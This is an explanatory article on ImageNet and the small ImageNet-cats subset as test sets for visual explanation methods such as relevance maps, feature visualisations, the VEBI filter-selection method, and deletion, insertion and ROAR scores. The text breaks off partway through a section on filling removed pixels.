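# ImageNet and the ImageNet-cats subset as benchmarks for testing visual explanation methods

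## What are ImageNet and the visual explanation methods tested on it?

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labeled with the kind of thing it shows, that computer vision researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and computes a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". The class with the highest score is its prediction. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple computing units whose settings are learned from examples. Nobody can tell from those settings why a network classified a given photograph as a cat. Visual explanation methods therefore produce pictures meant to show which parts of a photograph, or which learned features, a classifier relies on.

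Researchers test most of these methods on ImageNet. In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) also separately used a small subset called ImageNet-cats, which contains the 13 classes of domestic and wild cats.

### The make-up of ImageNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) takes its categories from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. A husky, for example, is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. WordNet has around 80,000 noun sets, and the team aimed to find 500 to 1,000 good photographs for most of them. For each category, they sent the synonyms to several web image search engines, added a word from the parent category where it fitted (so that "whippet" also became "whippet dog"), and repeated the search in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them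 more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, though only about one image search result in ten showed the right thing at the time.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, sorted the candidate images. They saw a batch of candidates with a definition of the category and marked the images that contained it. They were told to accept an object even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Several workers voted on each image, with the number of votes depending on how hard the category was. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that an image showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat, so the system kept collecting votes for Burmese cats until it reached a set confidence threshold. Independent checkers of a sample of categories found that 99.7% of the images were correct on average, but later audits of the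 labels do not support that figure.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. Hardly anyone tests explanations on all of it. Tests usually use the subset that the organisers fixed for their 2012 annual competition, ILSVRC-2012, and "ImageNet" alone generally means this subset. It has 1,000 classes, and Russakovsky and colleagues give its size as follows.

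| Part | Photographs | Photographs per class | Photographs with bounding boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | 523,966 |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

The organisers keep the labels of the test photographs secret, so studies of explanation methods mostly use the validation photographs. No class contains another, so "dog" and "husky" cannot both be classes, but two classes can be very similar. For 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, to test whether algorithms could tell apart things that look alike.

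Each photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows other things. Workers drew a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains all visible parts of an object, around each instance of the labelled class and nothing else. One worker drew the box, a second checked it, and a third looked for instances without a box. Averaged over the classes, an object fills 35.8% of its photograph. The annotations do not include outlines of objects or marks on their parts.

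### Explaining a prediction and interpreting a model

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish between explaining a model's decision and interpreting what the model has learned. An "explanation" identifies the features of one input that contributed to the decision on it, such as the features that led a classifier to call a particular photograph a tabby cat. An "interpretation" translates an abstract concept inside the model, such as the class of tabby cats in general, into something a person can look at or read. Oramas and colleagues make much the same distinction. This usage is far from universal, and Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, complain that authors sometimes use the two words interchangeably.

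The distinction between explanations and interpretations matters for testing because explanations of image classifiers are usually relevance maps, while interpretations are usually feature visualisations. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) produced both from one classifier that they had trained on the competition's photographs. They made relevance maps for single photographs and synthetic pictures for whole classes.

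### Relevance maps

A relevance map, often called a saliency map or an attribution map, is a heatmap that scores each pixel's contribution to one prediction. Each map explains the score of a chosen target class, usually the class the network predicted, though any other class can be used. Vandersmissen and Oramas sort the main methods into four families.

Gradient methods measure how much the score of the target class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the score near a given photograph by w·I + b, where I is the pixel values and w is the derivative of the score with respect to them. A pixel's relevance is the largest absolute value of w across its three colour channels. Raw gradients are noisy, so later variants average them over slightly altered copies of the photograph (SmoothGrad) or add them up along a path from an uninformative image to the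 real one (Integrated Gradients).

Class activation maps use the last convolutional layer of the network, where each filter produces a coarse grid showing how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each place. The method adds these grids together, giving more weight to those that matter for the target class, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. *Grad-CAM* (2016), the best-known version, takes the weights from gradients, so it works with many kinds of network. However, its maps are blurred because the grid has far fewer cells than the photograph has pixels.

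Another family of methods passes the class score itself backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the target class's score at the output and distributes it back layer by layer. The shares each unit passes back must add up to the relevance it received, so the pixel scores add up to the class score. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes DeepLIFT as scoring each unit by how much its activity on the photograph differs from its activity on a chosen reference image.

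Perturbation methods alter part of the image and measure how far the network's score falls, without examining the network's internals. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and built a heatmap from the changes in score. The later method RISE uses many random masks. The network may respond to the grey square itself, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) gives this as the reason for filling the square with random pixel values instead.

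Maps from different families of methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. Suppose a network's score is 2a + 5b, and in a given photograph feature a has the value 3 while feature b is absent and has the value 0. Sensitivity analysis, the gradient method as Montavon and colleagues define it, squares the derivatives and gives a relevance of 4 to a and 25 to b, even though b is absent. A decomposition that multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature gives 6 and 0, which add up to the score. According to Montavon and colleagues, sensitivity analysis explains what would make an image more or less a car, while decomposition explains what makes it a car. Ranking the two maps therefore requires first deciding which of these an explanation should address.

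### Feature visualisations

A feature visualisation shows what a unit inside the network responds to, and there are two ways to make one. The first, called activation maximisation, is to synthesise an image by optimisation. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for networks trained without labels, and Simonyan and colleagues say they were the first to apply it to ImageNet classifiers. They look for the image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the score of the chosen class and λ sets the strength of a penalty on extreme pixel values. The search starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels according to how each one affects the score, while the network stays fixed. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score rather than the probability because a probability also rises when the scores of all the other classes fall.

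Images made in this way are mostly grey, with scattered edges and patches of colour, and many look unnatural. One remedy is to add a second model that favours realistic pictures. Montavon and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network classified every synthetic digit with full certainty, with or without the second model, but the digits looked sharp and realistic only with it. Their realism therefore came from the second model and is not evidence about the classifier. They warn that a second model that fits its data too closely can hide the failures that someone checking the classifier wants to find.

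Researchers can instead collect real photographs by running a large set of images through the network and keeping those to which the unit responds most strongly, either whole or cropped to the patch that caused the response. *FICNN* (2023), a survey of interpretation methods, finds that whole images and patches are the most common forms of output, but notes that a set of whole images may not show a clear common pattern. Oramas and colleagues average the patches into a single picture. Because a strong response does not show that the unit matters for any decision, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) proposes choosing images by the unit's relevance to a prediction instead of its activity. The selection then depends on the class, so a unit that responds to stripes could have one set of images for tabby cats and another for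 zebras.

### One photograph and the missing ground truth

A photograph of a tabby cat asleep on a sofa might have the label "tabby cat", which means that enough workers saw a tabby somewhere in the picture. The bounding box shows where the cat is, though its corners also include some of the sofa. Both the label and the box describe the photograph and don't depend on any classifier.

A relevance map is specific to one network, one photograph and one target class. For "tabby cat" it might highlight the striped flank and the forehead and, more weakly, the arm of the sofa. The map for a furniture class should look different. A feature visualisation is not tied to a particular photograph. For the unit that produces the "tabby cat" score, it might be a synthetic image full of stripes, ears and eyes, and for a unit halfway through the network, a sheet of striped patches from cats, tigers and deckchairs.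 A viewer could reasonably guess from these images that the network has learned to detect stripes, but they don't show whether the stripes on the cat in a given photograph affected the prediction.

The map may have a bright patch on the sofa because the network learned from its training photographs that cats lie on furniture, so the sofa really did raise the score. Or the sofa may have had no effect, and the map is wrong. ImageNet cannot settle which, because its annotations record what is in the picture and roughly where, but not which pixels or features the model used. Testers lack ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the decision depended on, so they cannot directly check a map's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model uses.

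More careful annotation would not provide a ground truth for explanations. Vandersmissen and Oramas considered moving to a dataset with exact object outlines but decided against it because a map can locate the object accurately and still be a poor explanation. Oramas and colleagues object that scoring maps by their overlap with the object assumes that only the object counts as evidence and rules out the scene around it. They also note earlier work suggesting that people and networks can reach the same answer from different parts of an image, so human judgement does not solve the problem either. Two networks could also differ, one using the cat's ears and the other its coat. Each would then need its own ground truth for the same photograph, which an annotator who sees only the photograph cannot supply.

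Lapuschkin and colleagues, as described by Montavon and colleagues, measured how much a model relied on context by comparing the total relevance inside the bounding box with the total outside it. To do this, they had to assume that the map was correct. Anyone who uses a similar comparison to grade the map must instead assume that the model relied on the object, so one comparison cannot test both the model and the map at once.

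Feature visualisations have the same problem because ImageNet has no labels for what a network's units detect. Some researchers match units against other datasets in which people have marked concepts pixel by pixel. Oramas and colleagues point out that this can only find concepts someone has already annotated, and that adding each new one takes a lot of work.

### Why ImageNet became the usual test set

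Despite this, Vandersmissen and Oramas call the validation photographs the "de-facto baseline" of research on visual explanation. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) write that most methods for making relevance maps were tested on ImageNet or designed for it. Much of ImageNet's popularity is due to convenience. An explanation method needs a trained network to explain, and public software libraries provide networks already trained on the 1,000 classes. Vandersmissen and Oramas used two from the TorchVision library, VGG16 and ResNet-50, so that others could reproduce their results.

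A better reason to use ImageNet is that its photographs are closer to the conditions under which people use classifiers than the artificial images some researchers build for testing. The photographs come from many sources and show objects in different poses, partly hidden and against cluttered backgrounds. Artificial images allow full control over the relevant features, but Vandersmissen and Oramas see little guarantee that results on them carry over to realistic settings. ImageNet's bounding boxes also help because testers can score a map against them, although the score doesn't measure what testers would most like to know.

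Researchers also tend to choose ImageNet because earlier work used it. A new method looks more convincing when it can be compared with older ones on the same photographs and the same kind of network. Nguyen and colleagues say they chose a ResNet because earlier work on relevance maps had used that family widely. This makes comparisons easier to read, but much of the evidence comes from a few network designs. The class list also lets researchers make the task harder without training a new network. Nguyen and colleagues used the same pretrained network for all of ImageNet and for its 120 dog breeds.

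## What is ImageNet-cats, and what was it used to show?

Oramas and colleagues used ImageNet-cats alongside full ImageNet to test a method that finds the filters a network relies on for each class and uses them to explain individual predictions. The subset has 13 classes, each with about 1,300 training photographs and 50 test photographs, for a total of 17,550. Five of the classes are domestic cats (tabby, tiger cat, Persian cat, Siamese cat and Egyptian cat) and eight are wild (cougar, lynx, leopard, snow leopard, jaguar, lion, tiger and cheetah). ImageNet's 1,000 classes include no other members of the cat family, so anyone who has ImageNet can recreate the subset.

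They explained VGG-F, a small classifier from 2014. They took a copy already trained on full ImageNet and fine-tuned it by training it further on the cat photographs. The results on ImageNet-cats therefore describe a different network from the results on full ImageNet. Any difference between the explanations could come from the photographs, the extra training or the shorter list of classes.

### Choosing filters for each class

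VGG-F has thousands of filters. Inspecting every one is slow, and what each seems to detect depends partly on who is looking. Earlier work found that only a small share of a network's filters matter for its task, and Oramas and colleagues try to identify those filters automatically. They need no annotation beyond the class labels that came with the training photographs.

They first reduce each filter's response to a single number. For a convolutional filter, they square the values in its grid, add them up and take the square root to get the L2 norm. If the grid has a 3, a 4 and 0 everywhere else, the norm is 5. This number measures how strongly the pattern occurred but not where.

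Some layers have many more filters than others and would dominate the result. To prevent this, the method divides each number by its layer's total, so that the numbers in every layer add up to 1. Joining these numbers across layers gives a list x_i for photograph i, with one entry for each of the m filters. The method leaves out the end of the network, where the outputs already correspond to classes. In VGG-F, this means the last two of 21 layers, counting steps such as pooling as separate layers.

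The next step is a regression. For each class j, they look for weights w_j that make the weighted sum w_j·x_i close to 1 if photograph i belongs to the class and close to 0 if it doesn't. Over all the training photographs and all C classes, the problem is:

W* = argmin_W ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖²_F, subject to ‖w_j‖₁ ≤ μ for every class j from 1 to C

X contains the filter responses for all the photographs, W the weights for all the classes, and L the labels as ones and zeros. The first expression adds up the squared errors. The condition after it limits the sum of the absolute weights for each class to μ. This kind of limit, called a lasso, makes most of the weights exactly zero. The method selects the filters with nonzero weights.

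Oramas and colleagues set μ to 10 for every dataset. A higher value would select more filters, including specialised ones that help with unusual examples of a class. They preferred a small set that would work for most examples and take little computing time.

Suppose a layer has three filters that respond to dark faces, stripes and fur. Their normalised responses are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for a photograph of a Siamese cat, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for a photograph of a tiger. Many sets of weights for "Siamese cat" would give exactly 1 for the first photograph and 0 for the second. The set with the smallest sum of absolute values is about 2.67, −0.67 and 0. The fur filter gets a weight of 0 because it responds equally to both animals.

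Every photograph in ImageNet-cats shows a cat, so a filter that responds to all cats alike, such as a fur filter, is of little use in the regression. On full ImageNet, the same filter helps to tell a Siamese cat from a car or a castle. The filters selected on ImageNet-cats should therefore show what separates one kind of cat from another, and they may miss much of what the network uses to recognise a cat.

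On both datasets, the regression also has the weakness that it predicts the labels people gave the photographs rather than the network's own answers. A filter can get a large weight because it responds to something that often appears with a class, even if the network's later layers ignore that filter. If two filters carry the same information, the regression may keep one and drop the other, even though the network uses both. The regression therefore only identifies candidate filters, and a separate test is needed to show that the network depends on them.

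### From filters to heatmaps

To explain a prediction, Oramas and colleagues run the photograph through the network and note the predicted class. They multiply each filter's response by its weight for that class and select the filters with the largest products. In the example above, the products for the Siamese photograph are about 1.07 for the dark-face filter, −0.07 for the stripe filter and 0 for the fur filter, so they would show the dark-face filter. Because the responses are never negative, a filter with a negative weight can't outrank one that supports the prediction, so the explanation shows only evidence for the predicted class.

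Each selected filter gets its own heatmap, so a single prediction can have several. The heatmaps are made with guided backpropagation, which runs the network's operations in reverse from the filter's response to the pixels and removes the effect of units with negative contributions. On its own, this technique tends to cover the heatmap with a faint grid. The grid appears when the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves between positions, is larger than 1. The forward pass then shrinks the image, and reversing the shrinking leaves a regular pattern unrelated to the photograph.

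Their correction uses a stride of 1 in the backward pass and enlarges the signal to fit. If an operation has an input A pixels wide, a filter M pixels wide, padding of O pixels on each side and a stride of S, the width of its output is:

B = (A + 2·O − M)/S + 1

An 11-pixel filter that moves 4 pixels at a time across a 227-pixel image without padding produces an output 55 cells wide. If it moved 1 pixel at a time, the output would be 217 cells wide. The correction therefore stretches the signal from 55 cells to 217, copying the nearest value into each new cell, before passing it backwards.

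A heatmap made this way shows which pixels caused a filter to respond, but not how much the filter raised the score of the predicted class, which depends on the regression weight. *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations* (Behzadi Khormouji, 2023) replaced guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM partly for this reason. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the predicted output with respect to the selected filters, so it accounts for the rest of the network.

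### The evidence from the two datasets

Oramas and colleagues also built an8Flower, a set of artificial flower images in which they controlled the feature that distinguishes the classes. The table below lists their other tests. Half produced measurements, and the rest produced pictures for the reader to judge.

| Test | Evidence | Photographs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the selected filters to zero | Accuracy | ImageNet, ImageNet-cats and two other datasets | Accuracy fell further than with random filters |
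| Predict the class from the selected filters alone | Area under the ROC curve | Results by dataset | A small number of filters was enough |
| Cover the pixels that a heatmap marks | Change in the network's confidence | Dataset not named | A 2% difference from ordinary guided backpropagation |
| Average the patches that excite a filter | Pictures | ImageNet, ImageNet-cats and a fashion dataset | Many averages showed recognisable features |
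| Compare heatmaps by eye | Pictures | Several datasets, including ImageNet-cats | Less of a grid and finer detail |
| Change the target class | Pictures | Several datasets, including ImageNet and ImageNet-cats | The highlighted regions changed |

### Removing the selected filters

The ablation test is the strongest evidence that the method finds something the network uses. Oramas and colleagues set the selected filters to zero and measured how far the network's mean accuracy fell. They did this with filters chosen from the whole network and then only from its convolutional layers. For comparison, they removed randomly chosen filters from the same layers. The other two datasets in this test were MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion144k (photographs of people's clothing labelled by city).

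Removing the selected filters reduced accuracy more than removing random filters did. This answers part of the concern about the regression. If the selected filters only correlated with the classes and the network did not use them, removing them should have reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones.

The random baseline is quite easy to beat, however. The method assumes that most filters respond weakly or not at all to a given photograph, so a random selection probably includes many that contribute very little to the network's output. Removing filters that respond strongly could disturb the network more, whether or not they carry information about the class. Removing unselected filters that respond just as strongly would show whether response strength alone explains the difference. The published description also doesn't mention repeating the random selection, and a single draw could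 by chance include unusually important or unimportant filters.

Accuracy fell furthest when the removed filters came from the whole network. Oramas and colleagues conclude that the fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from all parts of the image, contain important information that methods limited to convolutional layers miss. However, the selections differed in size. Over the four datasets, those from the whole network contained 92, 46, 104 and 248 filters, and the matching selections from the convolutional layers contained 101, 28, 111 and 180. In two of the four cases, the whole-network selection lowered accuracy more with fewer filters, which supports their conclusion. In the other two, it had more filters, so some of the extra drop may come from removing more of the network.

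Full ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and even the largest of these selections would have far fewer filters, so classes must share them. A filter selected for one class will often be useful for others too, so it is not necessarily a detector for that class alone.

Because the test reports mean accuracy over all classes, it can't show whether the filters selected for Siamese cats matter specifically to that class. Removing only those filters could show whether accuracy falls further on Siamese cats than on the other 12 classes. ImageNet-cats would suit this test, since a network that could no longer recognize Siamese cats would still have 12 similar classes to choose from. Comparing the drop in accuracy between datasets also needs care, because random guessing is right 7.7% of the time with 13 classes but only 0.1% of the time with 1,000, and because ImageNet-cats has just 650 test photographs,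 which gives its accuracy figures a larger sampling error.

In a second measurement, Oramas and colleagues tried to identify each class from the selected filters alone, using different values of μ. They scored the results by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph from the class gets a higher score than one from outside it. A low μ, which selects few filters, was enough for good results. This shows that the filters contain information about the classes, but only the ablation test shows that the network uses it.

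### Average images

Oramas and colleagues show what a selected filter responds to by averaging the 100 image patches that activate it most strongly. In each photograph, they find where the filter responds most strongly and cut out its receptive field, the area of the image that can affect the response there. Since each patch is centred on the strongest response, the pattern the filter detects should fall in roughly the same position every time and remain visible in the average. Anything that varies from patch to patch should blur into a flat colour.

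They report that the averages for the cats show the dark head of the Siamese cat, the nose and mouth of the cougar and the fluffy white body of the Persian cat. Other averages show the fur patterns of the jaguar, leopard and tiger. Some show the colours of backgrounds such as walls, roads and vegetation, which a test that scored only overlap with the animal would count as errors.

The averages from full ImageNet instead show the outline of the whole scene for castles, churches and coasts, and the animal from several viewpoints for golden retrievers, hens, robins and magpies. Most of the filters selected on full ImageNet came from fully connected layers, where the receptive field is the entire photograph. Their averages combine 100 whole photographs, so they would tend to show outlines and viewpoints whatever the filters had learned. The difference between the two sets of averages is therefore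 weak evidence that the network uses fine details for cats and whole shapes for other things.

Whole photographs of one class can have a lot in common for reasons unrelated to the filter. People usually photograph a castle from the ground with sky above it, so the average of 100 such photographs will look like a castle. One way to check for this would be to average 100 randomly chosen photographs of the same class. If the result looked much the same as the first average, the first average would reflect the class more than the filter. Oramas and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

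They also chose which averages to put in the main paper, describing them as selected examples "with rich semantic representation". That is reasonable for illustrating a method, but it doesn't show how many averages were unreadable. Their supplement is more helpful for the cats because it orders each class's averages by relevance. They say that recognisable features appear within the first few, but nobody counted these features or asked independent viewers to describe what they saw.

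The most important limitation here is that the ablation test doesn't check whether people interpret the pictures correctly. Suppose that removing a filter makes the network worse at recognising Siamese cats, and that the filter's average image shows a dark head. A viewer will probably conclude that the filter detects Siamese faces, but it might instead respond to any dark patch surrounded by something pale, or to the pale coat around the face. Accuracy would drop by the same amount in each case. Oramas and colleagues recommend adding simple user studies to their measurements, to check that the explanations mean something to the people who will use them.

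### Comparing heatmaps and changing the class

Oramas and colleagues visually compare their heatmaps with ordinary guided backpropagation and with a filter's response grid enlarged to the size of the photograph. Their cat examples come from an early layer of the network and a late convolutional one. In the early layer, the stride correction visibly reduces the grid pattern left by ordinary guided backpropagation. In the late layer, their heatmaps mark smaller and more precise areas than the enlarged grids. Guided backpropagation also works for fully connected layers, which have no response grid to enlarge.

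They suggest that the blurred grids may be one reason why earlier researchers who inspected such maps by hand thought that networks had learned to detect meaningful parts. An enlarged grid from a late layer covers a large area, so the network can appear to be looking at a whole part of an object, such as a head, when a much smaller detail caused the response.

Reducing the grid pattern is an improvement, because the pattern comes from the backward pass and not from the photograph. But it doesn't show that the remaining bright pixels mark relevant features. Oramas and colleagues address this with an occlusion test, in which they cover patches of the photograph, favoring places that the heatmap marks as relevant. They add patches to cover up to the most relevant 30% of the image, and measure how the network's confidence changes. The mean difference from ordinary guided backpropagation was 2%,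 which they take as a sign that their heatmaps stay focused on relevant features while looking better. Because the difference is so small, the main argument for the correction is that the heatmaps look better. They also don't name the dataset used in this test, so the 2% figure can't be treated as a result for ImageNet-cats.

The 2019 version of the paper adds a check on class sensitivity. Other researchers had begun to ask for this check because some heatmaps hardly change with the class they are meant to explain. In the cat example, Oramas and colleagues switch the target class from tabby to jaguar for the same photograph, and the heatmap highlights different regions. They find a similar change in examples from full ImageNet.

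The published examples show only that the marked regions differ between classes. This rules out one failure, a heatmap that looks the same for every class, but the method almost guarantees some difference. Each class has its own regression weights, so changing the target class will usually select different filters, which will usually mark different pixels. That would happen even if the weights for "jaguar" had little to do with how the network recognises jaguars. Covering the regions marked for each class in turn would give better evidence. If the heatmaps are right, covering the "jaguar" regions should lower the jaguar score more than covering the "tabby" regions does.

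### Use of the subset since the original paper

Other researchers do not appear to have adopted ImageNet-cats, so it is better seen as one paper's test set than as an established benchmark. Oramas and colleagues' project page provides code for running their method on the cats, but the dataset it releases is an8Flower. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2019), a two-page summary of the work, includes scores only for the artificial flowers. All their numerical comparisons with Grad-CAM and its variants also use the flowers. There is no published ImageNet-cats score for new explanation methods to beat.

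The method, known as VEBI, stayed in use longer than ImageNet-cats. *FICNN* lists it among the methods that find features for each class after training, and notes that, unlike several better-known ones, it uses every layer of the network. Behzadi Khormouji compared it with ProtoPNet and a topic-based method on photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces, measuring how well the heatmaps overlapped with annotated parts, such as facial features. ImageNet-cats has no such annotations, so it could not have been used for this test.

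VEBI performed best overall, and Behzadi Khormouji names four of the six combinations of network and dataset as examples. For a fair comparison, that version of VEBI used only the last convolutional layer, as the other two methods do, so it left out the fully connected layers that Oramas and colleagues had found important in their ablation test. Because of this and the switch to Grad-CAM, the later scores come from a substantially different method and can't confirm the ImageNet-cats results.

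## How is a relevance map tested by changing pixels?

In their occlusion test, Oramas and colleagues covered the pixels that a heatmap marked and measured the change in the network's confidence. Most tests of relevance maps on ImageNet use a version of this idea. If a map correctly identifies the pixels a prediction depends on, changing those pixels should affect the prediction more than changing others does. Testers need only a photograph, a classifier and a map, and don't have to know in advance what the classifier relies on.

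### Deletion and insertion

The paper that introduced RISE also introduced two widely used scores, deletion and insertion. To measure deletion, testers rank a photograph's pixels by relevance and replace them with a neutral fill such as black or grey, starting with the most relevant. After each step, they run the altered photograph through the classifier and record the probability of the target class. The deletion score is the area under the curve that plots this probability against the share of pixels removed. With a good map, the evidence for the class is removed early, so the curve falls steeply and the area is small.

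Suppose the probability of "tabby cat" is 0.9 for the intact photograph and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 after removing 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels. Each strip under the curve is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the values at its two ends:

0.25 × [(0.9 + 0.5)/2 + (0.5 + 0.2)/2 + (0.2 + 0.1)/2 + (0.1 + 0)/2] = 0.3125

The deletion area is about 0.31. A map that ranked the sofa above the cat might give 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, for an area of about 0.66.

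Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most relevant pixels first. With a good map, the class probability rises early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

The number of steps affects both scores. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the deletion area as the mean probability over the altered photographs:

deletion = (1/N) · Σ f(I_k), for k from 1 to N

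Here I_k is the photograph without its k most relevant pixels and f is the probability of the target class. With the four steps above, this formula gives 0.2 instead of 0.31 because it leaves out the intact photograph. The two calculations give nearly the same result when there are thousands of small steps.

Both scores use only the order of the pixels. A map that puts almost all its relevance on one ear gets the same score as a map that spreads it over the whole cat if both rank the pixels in the same order. The scores also depend on the classifier's initial confidence. If every probability in the example were halved, with the first at 0.45, the area would be halved too, although the map would be no better.

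### Average drop and increase in confidence

Another pair of scores changes the photograph only once. Testers scale the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiply each pixel by its relevance, so that relevant pixels stay as they are and irrelevant ones go dark. If I is the photograph, S the map, S∘I their product and F the probability of the target class, the drop for one photograph is:

drop = max(0, F(I) − F(S∘I)) / F(I)

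Average drop is the mean of this value over all the photographs, as a percentage, and lower is better. Increase in confidence is the percentage of photographs for which F(S∘I) > F(I), and higher is better. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%. If it rises to 0.9 instead, the drop counts as 0 and the photograph counts towards the increase in confidence. Vandersmissen and Oramas interpret such a rise as a sign that the multiplication removed conflicting information, which in the tabby photograph might be the sofa.

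A map that gives every pixel a relevance of 1 is useless, but it gets a perfect average drop of 0 because the photograph doesn't change. A map made of thin lines or scattered dots can score badly even if it is useful, because it blacks out nearly everything, including most of the cat. Vandersmissen and Oramas's results for ImageNet photographs fit this pattern. RISE and Grad-CAM, which produce smooth maps, had average drops of 14.0% and 15.0%, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which produce grainy ones, both had drops of about 97%. Confidence increased for 43.9% of photographs with RISE and for only 1.7% with SmoothGrad. Some of that gap may reflect how much of each photograph stayed visible.

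### The problem of unnatural images

The main objection to all four scores is that the classifier was not trained on pictures altered in this way. Its class score may fall on a photograph full of grey patches because evidence was removed, or simply because the damaged picture is unlike the training images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it. This means a deletion curve can fall steeply even when pixels are removed in random order.

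The damage from deleting pixels doesn't necessarily cancel out when two maps are compared, even if the test removes the same number of pixels for each, because the holes form different patterns. Scattered dots put sharp edges all over the picture, while a single solid hole leaves everything around it intact.

Networks also differ in how robust they are to masked pixels. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, searched for the smallest set of pixels that preserved a network's top prediction with all other pixels set to one fixed value. They tested 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average share of pixels needed ranged from 5% for one of the large ConvNeXt models to 25% for an Inception model. The search selects the pixels that work and may leave the network with very low confidence, so these results don't show that masking is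 harmless. Kelly and colleagues suggest, however, that the size of the set indicates how robust a network is to masked images. If so, a deletion score partly measures the network's robustness to masking.

Some explanation methods have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists unrealistic altered inputs and dependence on the chosen reference value among the common failures of methods that score input features. RISE makes its maps by masking photographs, and deletion then scores those maps by masking photographs again. If a network reacts oddly to masks, this could affect the map and the test in the same way and make the map look more faithful than it is.

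### Retraining on the altered photographs

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They made a relevance map for every training and test photograph and replaced the most relevant 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs and measured its accuracy on the altered test photographs. Retraining ensures that the network has learned from photographs altered in the same way as those it is tested on. The better the map, the further accuracy should fall. For comparison, they removed pixels at random and pixels chosen by a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the network.

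On ImageNet, removing the pixels ranked highest by raw gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did. These methods also did no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants of it did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the individual maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues found the same pattern on photographs of birds and of food.

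ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain, so its results don't establish that gradient maps are worse than guesswork. If the original network recognises tabbies by their stripes, a correct map marks the stripes. A new network trained on tabbies without stripes could learn to use the ears instead. Its accuracy would then hardly fall, and the correct map would get a bad score.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of redundancy can hide a map's value. They therefore remove pixels in increasing amounts, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the copies of the information are gone. They tested this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, ranked in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and removal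 reached the informative ones. The experiment shows that retraining can expose a bad ranking. It is less reassuring for photographs, where a cat's face, coat and outline may each be enough to identify it. ROAR is a better test of how much information the pixels held about the class than of which pixels the original network used.

The shape of the removed area also matters. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can infer much of the missing content when the removed pixels are scattered. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry maps, which may explain some of the two variants' lead.

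ROAR also takes a lot of computation. For ImageNet, Hooker and colleagues made 180 altered versions of the dataset, including some that kept the most relevant pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each. Few other groups had the computing power to do this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels of removal with three training runs each, or 120 runs in all. According to the paper, this was not possible on ImageNet, so the runs used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

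### Filling holes from neighbouring pixels

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) traces a further flaw in retraining to the shape of the removed regions. Suppose the class depends only on whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, so the tester removes it and leaves a grey hole in the same place. The retrained network can infer the class from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map fails the test.

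They describe the leak with an identity from information theory:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

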